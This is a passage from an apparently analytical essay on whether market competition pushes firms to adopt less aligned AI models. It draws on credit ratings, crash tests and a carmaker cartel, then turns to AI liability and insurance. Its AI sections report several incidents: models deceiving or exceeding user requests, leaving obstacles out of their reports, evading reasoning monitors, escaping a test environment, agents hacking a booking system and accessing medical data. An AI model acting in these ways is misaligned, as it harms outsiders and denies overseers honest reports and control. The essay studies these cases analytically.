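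Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead expanded in industries where default was becoming harder to predict. If it had, firms' accounts should also have become less useful for predicting default, but they didn't. They also repeated the analysis using a forecast of Fitch's growth based only on its 1995 share, which later changes in the industries couldn't have affected.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore disputed, and this case is weaker evidence than the New York garages.

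The evidence from government bond ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from four agencies between 2000 and 2016 and reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS did. DBRS itself seems to have rated fairly leniently to win business. Greater regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

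Competition seems to work better when the people who use a judgment also pay for it. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, who found that competition had positive effects among analysts who recommend shares. These analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations, not by the companies they assess. They also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right. Either of these facts could explain the result.

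Another study they cite found that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. This finding depends on a particular model of what the correct ratings would have been, but it is still a reason to doubt that a new competitor always makes raters more lenient.

### Safety that buyers can see

American car buyers have two main sources of crash ratings. The federal government's New Car Assessment Program crashes new cars, tests how easily they roll over, and rates them from one to five stars, as GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) describes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own tests. Insurers pay many of the costs of a crash, so they have a financial reason to tell buyers which cars are safer.

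In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder frontal test, the small overlap test, in which only the outer edge of the car's front takes the impact. Virtually all cars were already getting good ratings in its older frontal test, so that test no longer gave buyers much reason to prefer one car to another. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating in the new test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. People who choose a well-rated car may also drive more carefully, so the car's design may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that the rating measures something that matters in real crashes.

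Some evidence suggests that crash-test ratings affect what people buy. In May 2013, IIHS published results for small SUVs, in which the Subaru Forester won an award and the Jeep Patriot was among five models with the lowest rating. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* describes a survey of dealers soon afterwards. Subaru dealers said the result had improved customers' opinion of the Forester and increased its sales, which matched earlier findings for a Volvo model. Sales of the Patriot didn't change. The good rating therefore seems to have affected sales more than the poor one.

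This is fairly weak evidence about sales. It depends on what dealers reported over a short period, and a model that wins an award gets publicity as well as a rating. The survey also can't show whether the extra Subaru buyers would otherwise have bought a less safe car.

Carmakers' response is easier to see. IIHS's *About our tests* reports that after the small overlap test appeared, carmakers strengthened the structure of their cars and improved the airbags, and most models soon earned good ratings. In a new test of systems that warn of a crash and brake automatically, only three of ten small SUVs passed. *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test* reports that less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the top two grades. The second group wasn't limited to small SUVs, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

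Safety became a way for carmakers to compete with one another, even if drivers didn't care whether their own cars were safer than other people's. In IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, a researcher calls safety ratings an important marketing tool and says they led carmakers to introduce improvements faster.

Competition over a rating improves what the rating measures. The first small overlap test crashed cars on the driver's side. IIHS later added a passenger-side test, which would have been unnecessary if it could have relied on carmakers to strengthen both sides equally. The ratings also cover only the people inside the car, so a star rating for the Ford Excursion in Frank's example wouldn't show the extra danger to the family in the Honda Civic.

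Competition changed new car models within a few years, but people kept driving their old cars, so safer ones spread slowly. Twenty-three years after IIHS introduced its older frontal test, only 64% of cars on American roads had a good rating on it. Six years after the small overlap test began, the figure for that test was 14%.

Safety ratings don't always change which cars sell. In 2016 the British charity Global NCAP gave zero stars to several popular Indian cars, including the Mahindra Scorpio and the Renault Kwid. Carmakers objected to the test speed of 64 kilometres an hour. Modi reports in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test* that sales had grown despite the bad ratings. This shows that a popular model can get a bad public score on the buyer's own safety without visibly losing sales. It doesn't show that buyers ignored safety, since sales might have grown even faster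 with good ratings. A family also can't use the ratings to choose a safer car if every car it can afford has zero stars.

American carmakers also had to meet federal safety standards, whatever buyers wanted. Crash ratings gave them a reason to exceed those standards, and the standards stopped manufacturers from selling much less safe cars at lower prices. The evidence on crash ratings therefore can't show how well the ratings would have worked without a legal minimum.

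### When competitors agreed to do less

Cooperation between competitors can also suppress a safer option. Large diesel cars spray their exhaust with a urea solution, sold in Europe as AdBlue, that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Carmakers wanted drivers to refill the fluid only at the annual service, so a car with a small tank had to use it sparingly and emitted more NOx. A larger tank costs more and takes up boot space, and managers at the German carmakers liked small tanks partly because they left room for golf bags.

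In July 2021 the European Commission decided that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had broken competition law by coordinating the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills. The conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014, according to a letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports fines of €875 million for BMW and Volkswagen. Daimler paid nothing because it informed on the others first. BMW Group maintained in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) that the talks had not influenced its product decisions.

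Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimated the agreement's effects using sales and prices in seven European countries from 2007 to 2018, along with tank sizes and on-road emissions measurements. Tanks held 16 litres on average, about 13 litres less than the cars needed to meet the NOx limit. The diesels emitted about three times that limit on average, and more than 70% of the tested models exceeded it.

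They then used an economic model of the car market to estimate the cost of a larger tank. Each extra litre cost the manufacturer €42, and buyers would pay €231 to avoid losing the boot space that a tank of the right size would take. The safer option therefore put a carmaker at a disadvantage of nearly €800 a car, more than the €687 cost of the cleaning system itself.

This would seem to give each carmaker enough reason to fit small tanks without an agreement, but breaking the limit alone was riskier than breaking it together. A carmaker that did so alone would have taken customers from its competitors, giving them a reason to report it, and regulators might have noticed its unusually small tanks. If several carmakers broke the limit together, none of them would want an investigation, and each could expect less of the blame. The German government might also hesitate to punish much of an important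 national industry. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together reduced the penalties the three firms expected by at least €69–345 million.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate the net loss to society, after counting the gains to carmakers and buyers, at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. They consider the Commission's fines, which were €2.7 billion before discounts, enough to make up for the loss. But that amount covers only losses towards the lower end of their range, and the €875 million that BMW and Volkswagen had to pay was less than the lowest estimate.

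It is harder to say whether competition alone would have produced clean cars. In one scenario, every carmaker would have complied without the agreement, because each would have feared being the only one caught. In another, the industry would have broken the limit anyway, and the agreement only made the three firms' tanks even smaller. The first scenario depends on how carmakers expected penalties to change with their competitors' choices, which nobody can observe directly. The second has some support in the data. Most other carmakers' tanks were also too small, although the German firms used about 8% less fluid relative to fuel than those carmakers.

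The Commission objected that the firms had agreed to limit how far they cleaned emissions beyond what the rules required, and it did not decide whether their cars broke the emissions limit. Alé-Chilet and colleagues, by contrast, define compliance by what a car emits on the road, although at the time a car only had to pass in the laboratory to be approved for sale.

When Europe moved to a more realistic test, the three carmakers' diesels used more fluid and their emissions fell from about 2.8 times the limit to roughly 1.5 times. The new test may not be the only cause, since the Volkswagen scandal had meanwhile made regulators and the public more suspicious. Even so, carmakers that had described larger tanks as costly and inconvenient were able to use more fluid once the rules made it harder to avoid.

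This case and Hu and colleagues' finding that carmakers facing more competition broke the limit more often can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Competition for buyers gave carmakers a reason to save money and boot space by letting their cars pollute more. It also gave them a reason to report a competitor who cheated. The agreement removed only the second reason, since the three firms still competed with other carmakers for buyers.

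The Commission's competition department did not object to the three firms jointly developing software to control the fluid dose, standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, or setting minimum quality requirements for parts. It explained in its letter that each firm could still set stricter requirements for its parts, and that a standard opening let drivers use any bottle or pump. The firms could also share data to plan a refilling network, provided the data were anonymous and combined. The unlawful agreement concerned the features on which they might otherwise have competed to offer a cleaner car.

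### Conditions for survival

The table counts the cases that support each condition. Some cases come from comparisons within a single industry, so they are not all independent. Crash ratings are the only clear example of competition improving safety beyond a legal minimum. Car buyers could see the difference in safety and also bore much of the harm, so this example can't show which factor mattered more.

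| Condition | Cases in support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyers could see which product was safer and bore much of the harm** | One: American crash ratings | Popular Indian cars sold well with zero stars |
| **Regulators used a test that was hard to fake** | Two: newer cars in New York, European diesels after the test changed | Newer cars fail less often, and the Volkswagen scandal also put pressure on carmakers |
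| **Regulators watched firms more closely** | One: ratings of government bonds | Regulators may have tightened supervision when other things were changing too |
| **The people who relied on a judgment paid for it** | One: share analysts | Investors also learn quickly whether an analyst was right |
| **Strictness cost the firm few customers** | One: New York facilities testing their own fleets or luxury cars | Fleets and luxury cars differ from ordinary cars in other ways |
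| **Competitors had reason to report a violator** | None directly; one economic model of the German carmakers | The industry might have broken the limit anyway |

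## Cases where safety and capability pulled apart

AI companies have recently faced choices like the carmakers', sometimes giving up a capable product for safety and sometimes keeping a risky one. Pressure on them can come from adopters, rival providers, investors or governments. Only pressure from adopters is directly relevant to whether competition among the firms that use AI raises the alignment tax. The other kinds matter mainly because they affect which models adopters can buy.

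### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). For example, if a vending operator asked such an agent to reorder drinks, it might sign a year's contract with a new supplier.

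OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the model's scores, so outsiders can't say how much performance it gave up. The delay is easier to estimate, because the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have. By Tunguz's estimate, a frontier model keeps the lead for about 41 days, so a provider delayed by close to seven weeks could miss its entire time in the lead.

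*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. These customers do seem to have pushed back against a safety decision, but a promise to leave is easy to make, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many left. Those who left may also have ended up with a model that was at least as well aligned.

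The day after the announcement, Jackson predicted that rivals would take advantage of the delay. Jackson thought that Anthropic might do so and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, had strong reasons to rush out their own models despite safety concerns. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, but there is no public sign that it brought the date forward.

OpenAI had reasons besides caution to hold the model back. Its agents had already targeted outside organisations, and it would have struggled to defend another incident if its own tests had marked the model as deceptive. Its customers could also still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Jackson thought some people would call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

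The replacement wasn't clearly better aligned than the model already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted a model that was roughly the same as its predecessor after rejecting one that was worse.

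Even a clear improvement in the scores would have left some doubt. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, had warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the withheld model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He supported OpenAI's decision but said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

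OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 mainly on performance and price. Its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts the section on safety and alignment after five sections on what the models can do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra's token prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that early complaints were about quality. One entrepreneur called the model basically unusable eight minutes after the launch, and other developers found it unstable and poor at communicating. Developers notice faults like these within an hour of starting work.

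### What earlier precautions cost customers

OpenAI had already accepted delays that summer. By its own account, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to tighten security after its agents acted against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

The release of GPT-6 Astra was also delayed. OpenAI concluded that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, and added safety testing, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In September, OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations in a special access programme. Many paying subscribers saw a wait screen, according to the design company ZURB. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy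 rollout", and a colleague offered subscribers a usage-limit reset that they could save for later for each day without access.

The offer suggests that OpenAI took customers' impatience seriously. But safety testing was only one cause of the wait. OpenAI had also handled the launch badly, and subscribers may have minded not being given a date more than they minded the delay.

Businesses that got the model faced a smaller, continuing problem. OpenAI runs automatic checks that can stop an agent if it seems to be doing something unauthorised, and it acknowledged that they can also pause legitimate work, Fast Company Middle East reported. If the checks wrongly stopped one job in 200, and an employee needed ten minutes to restart each, a firm running 2,000 jobs a day would lose 100 minutes of staff time daily. Most firms could easily tolerate that, but a firm whose agents have to respond within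 seconds might not, especially if a competitor's agents ran without such checks.

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, describes much greater disruption, claiming that some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks when OpenAI paused training in August. This is doubtful because a pause in training wouldn't by itself interrupt models already in use, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't yet on sale. Voss also attributes the pause to the model's cybersecurity rating, while OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face incident.

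### Incidents that customers could ignore

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. In one of the most serious, agents accessed Australian government medical data, and Jackson writes that OpenAI seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. If buyers punish misconduct, OpenAI should have lost some business over these cases.

No public figures show whether OpenAI lost business because of the incidents. Its customers were also reacting to new models, lower prices and the cancelled release, so even a fall in sales would be hard to attribute to the incidents. Firms also had a fairly good reason to stay, since Jackson blames OpenAI's failure to secure its models internally, and the victims were outside organisations. A travel company whose booking agent worked well, for example, could read about the medical data and have lost nothing itself.

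Customers who left OpenAI might not have got a better-behaved model either. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in UK AISI's July test. Buyers also had conflicting test results on OpenAI's own models. In simulations that UK AISI published on the day OpenAI confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI's tests had found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

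Governments and the press put most of the pressure on OpenAI over these incidents. Adopters may have added to it by asking for a discount or a contract that made OpenAI pay for damage, but such negotiations are usually private.

### Moonshot removes some hacking skill

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement.

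Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, so its result is an unusually clean measurement of how much a precaution reduces capability. But it compared them only on hacking, the ability it meant to reduce. Most adopters would care more about whether the precaution also made the model worse at ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It was therefore still competitive at coding, but nobody can tell whether the precaution lowered its score without a coding score for the version that lacked it.

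Removing hacking material also reduces what criminals can do with the model, but it doesn't necessarily make the model honest. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find the answers online. Removing the material might make such an escape harder without making the model less likely to try. Moonshot did report that false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

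A security company that uses AI to look for flaws in its clients' software might have preferred DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. But V4.1 Flash's lead on OpenRouter probably has little to do with its hacking ability, since most users want help with other things. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

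Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a provider has to limit its abilities before release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot also had political reasons to look responsible, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The pressure to limit the model's hacking ability therefore seems to have come from governments and public opinion. Adopters apparently neither asked for the limit nor punished Moonshot for it.

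### A buyer that rejected the limits

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the only case here in which a named buyer openly fought a provider's restrictions. According to Voss, Anthropic refused to let the department use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it.

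On 28 August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for exercising its right to free speech, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the order. A second case was still pending in mid-September before a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic had kept its restrictions at the risk of losing its government business.

The department was an adopter, but it had powers that ordinary adopters lack. A law firm that dislikes a provider's terms can buy another model, but it can't order other firms to drop the provider too. Anthropic's refusal was therefore expensive mostly because of government power, and the threatened loss is little evidence of what private customers would do.

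It's also uncertain whether competition explains the department's position. A military that expects its enemies to use AI without limits may feel strong pressure to do the same, as in Frank's arms race. But the department may have objected to a supplier deciding how it could use what it had bought. The dispute also wasn't about how the model behaves when nobody checks, and a perfectly honest model with no restrictions on its use might have satisfied the department.

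### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company revised the policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* the company did this because of competitive pressure and because it needed enough flexibility to remain viable.

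Kaplan's reasoning resembles that of the racing firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. On this reasoning, if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, it would lose customers and income without much reducing the danger. Voss is more critical and sees the decision as evidence that companies revise voluntary commitments once they become commercially inconvenient. Both can be right, because a promise that is too expensive to keep when rivals are close offers little protection in the situation it was meant for.

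The same model implies that Anthropic also gave up some of its power to persuade rivals to slow down. OpenAI's pauses later in the year suggest that a company can stop briefly without ruin, since 极客公园 reports that OpenAI's next Astra model came second on Artificial Analysis's main index, with 62 points to Fable 5.2's 65. But a pause until safeguards catch up could last far longer than a few weeks.

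Kaplan attributed the pressure to rival providers, and investors probably added to it. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they would have to justify by continually improving their models. She adds that they had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer. Adopters contributed indirectly, because a rival's model threatens Anthropic only if customers are willing to switch to it. The dispute with the Pentagon arose around the same time, so the timing alone can't separate the effects of rivals, investors and the government.

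### When users objected, and when they chose

Users have also pushed a provider towards better behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its widely used GPT-4o model to make it "more intuitive and effective". The new version flattered people so much that they complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. VentureBeat reports that ordinary users found the flattery annoying, while companies with thousands of standardised tasks found the change disruptive.

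OpenAI gave up little by rolling back the update, because the earlier version still existed. Users could also see the problem in every conversation, which made this a much easier case than an agent that deceives somebody else. The companies may have objected more to the sudden change than to the flattery. A firm that has spent weeks fitting its instructions to one model would dislike an unannounced replacement even if the new model were more honest.

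Some companies do mention safety when they explain their choice of model, which is evidence that a model's conduct can help sell it. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers, told VentureBeat that Anthropic put more emphasis on safety and security than other providers. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, found in its own evaluation that Claude stood out for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

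Neither company seems to have given up performance for safety. Palo Alto Networks reported that it developed new features 20–30% faster after choosing Claude, so its choice had no visible alignment tax. However, satisfied customers are the most likely to give journalists quotes. Simon Smith, an executive at the health marketing company Klick Health, described something closer to a trade-off, but he objected to style rather than any risk. He found GPT-5.2 more mechanical than its predecessor and kept using Claude for business writing, although he thought OpenAI's strongest versions were probably the smartest models available for research.

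OpenAI's decisions to delay one new model and withhold another for safety reasons are documented, but it made them as a provider. No adopter appears to have said publicly that it refused or postponed a newer model because the model was less aligned. Some may have made that choice without disclosing it. A company that stays with an older model has little reason to announce it, and good reason to keep it from competitors if the decision makes its work slower or worse.

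## Liability, legal duties and agreements between AI companies

An adopter that doesn't care about alignment would still choose the better-aligned model if damages, insurance and fines made the other one more expensive, but at present they rarely do. Much of the relevant law is unsettled or not yet in force, and it is least effective when victims never notice the harm.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

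Courts can hold a company responsible for what its AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger knew he had lost money and had a screenshot to prove why, but a supplier who loses a sale because of an invented bid usually doesn't know and has no proof.

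Liability is harder to assign when an agent harms an outsider. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The model's maker, the cloud company, the firm that customised the agent and the user could each be partly to blame. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who owes damages when an agent goes rogue.

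The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, which would make them pay for harm however careful they had been. Victims would instead have to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. If the same standard applies to companies that use AI, a vending operator could argue that it ran the same model as all its competitors. That defence can fail, as it did in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when a US appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios although most tugs didn't carry them. But a victim would first have to persuade a court that a more honest model was available and that a careful operator would have known about it.

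Undetected harm is a larger problem. In the two-firm example, damages have to exceed one and a half times the harm before either firm prefers the aligned model. If only one victim in ten discovers the harm and wins, each award has to exceed 15 times the harm. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, which makes awards of that size difficult to win.

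Contracts can move these costs between provider and adopter. An AI company can make clients pay for lawsuits that arise from high-risk uses or from the clients' own changes to a model, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains. Software suppliers also commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer paid in the past year. Under that limit, an operator that paid $12,000 for its model that year and lost $200,000 in a lawsuit could recover at most $12,000 from the provider.

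The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that providers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix a model. The objection is reasonable, but these contracts also make the company adopting a model bear more of the harm itself, which gives it more reason to buy the aligned model if it can tell which one that is.

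### Strict liability and its drawbacks

Under strict liability, the owner of a tiger pays if it hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports growing interest in treating AI companies the same way. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models pay, exempt adopters, and void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses.

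Provider liability could still affect adopters through prices. Suppose the law made providers pay for all harm, not only catastrophes. In the two-firm example, the provider of the capable model would add 10 to its price to cover the harm. Each firm would still gain 15 from running it, so both would buy it, just as they do when they pay the damages themselves. Charging the provider has a clear advantage because the provider can change the model. The main disadvantage is that the provider can't easily see which clients supervise their agents, so careful clients may pay as much as careless ones.

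Kahn lists several possible drawbacks of strict liability, including that it might not work, could reduce open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last is plausible because a provider that pays for every client's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. Open-weight models are a difficult case because a company that gives a model away can't add expected damages to its price. The institute's bill would nevertheless make such a company liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues more generally that giving something away shouldn't excuse carelessness. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms.

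American proposals differ on how much liability adopters should bear. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes a White House recommendation that states shouldn't hold developers liable when others use their models unlawfully. An Illinois bill would shield developers from liability even for catastrophes. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to developers and make firms liable if they misuse AI and harm someone, the National Law Review reports. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

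A new EU product-liability directive takes effect in December 2026 and will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software. It compensates individuals but not companies, so it wouldn't help a supplier that lost business to a dishonest agent.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance weakens the effect of liability if firms pay the same premium whichever model they run. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that this exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from general liability policies. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), reports that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion.

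Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes a forecast that 95% of insurers would use the new exclusions immediately. By July it was still unclear how many had done so, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

A firm without insurance cover pays for more of the harm its AI agents cause, which should make it more careful. But it may respond by using less AI rather than by choosing a different model. Allen (2026) worries about this outcome in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The exclusion also changes little for an invented bid, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses like the supplier's.

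Insurers could do more for alignment by basing premiums on the AI model a customer uses. The honest model in the earlier example cost a vending operator $900 a month more than the cheaper one, or $10,800 a year. If the operator's insurance cost $3,000 a year with the honest model and $15,000 with the cheaper one, the honest model would be $1,200 a year cheaper overall. To set such premiums, an insurer would need to know how often each model causes losses. That takes years of claims data, but firms replace their models within months.

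An audit could partly substitute for claims data. AIUC already certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, as a basis for insuring them. Fenwick compares AI with cyber risk, where insurers first added exclusions and later sold separate policies. Munich Re and Armilla already sell AI insurance, so a similar market may be forming.

### Duties on firms that use AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on adopters, which it calls deployers, if they use AI for a purpose it classes as high-risk, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

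These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the duties apply, a firm could still comply while using a less aligned model, provided it supervised the model properly. A vending operator's pricing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

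American banks have had to think about such checks for longer. Guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, told banks to have people who neither built nor used a model test it, and to test it again after important changes. The guidance was written with statistical models in mind, such as those that predict loan defaults. Hospitals have looser guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and in 2025 advised them to monitor the quality of their AI tools after introducing them.

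Nobody appears to have measured whether such checks slow upgrades, but they probably do, since companies in general often need weeks to swap a model. If a bank's check takes 12 weeks and a new model takes the lead every six, the bank can adopt at most every second leader. This puts it at little disadvantage against other banks that do the same check, but it could lose customers to a lending app that doesn't. The check also delays improvements in conduct. Claude Opus 4.8 largely dropped the deceptive tactics that Andon Labs had seen in earlier versions, but a bank with a 12-week check would have had to wait to adopt it.

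### Ratings that buyers could compare

A bank that wanted its check of a model to include honesty would have no standard score to use. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models on how they respond to dangerous requests rather than on honesty. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, so it can't help a buyer choose between two models from the same provider. KnownLieBench and Andon Labs' simulations come closer to what an adopter needs, but each covers only some models and situations.

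A good rating would also require a lot of testing. If a model doesn't lie in any of 64 test cases, its true rate of lying in such cases could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a lie. A tester would have to repeat this for every new version, and the result would mean little if the model recognised the test.

Providers might open their models to such testing in return for legal protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) describes proposals that would give companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices. Buyers would learn more about each model, but victims would lose their right to sue, so the bargain makes sense only if the audits are good.

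### A limit for every provider

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

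A shared limit on the models that adopters can buy would work very differently from a pause by one company. In the two-firm example, the capable model scores 100 and the aligned one 95. If one provider withdraws its capable model, the firms can buy a similar one elsewhere. They end up with 90 each, as before, and the cautious provider loses two customers. If no provider may sell a model that scores above 95, neither firm can gain a lead by giving up alignment, and each gets 95. Even a firm that pays for only a little of the harm then prefers the aligned model, unless a less aligned one is cheaper.

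A capability limit can work without closing the whole gap. A firm picks the capable model only if (1 + r)g > sH. With r = 2 and the firm paying for all of the harm of 10, it picks the aligned model once g is below about 3.3, so a limit of 98 would be enough. If the firm pays for only 40% of the harm, g has to be below about 1.3, and the limit has to be 96. The more of the harm the firm pays for, the higher the limit can be.

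OpenAI's proposal aims to prevent loss of control of future systems, though, and most adopters use models well below today's frontier. A limit above the best current model would not change their present choices and could only stop the gap from growing later. A capability limit also applies equally to honest and dishonest models of the same ability.

### What to measure

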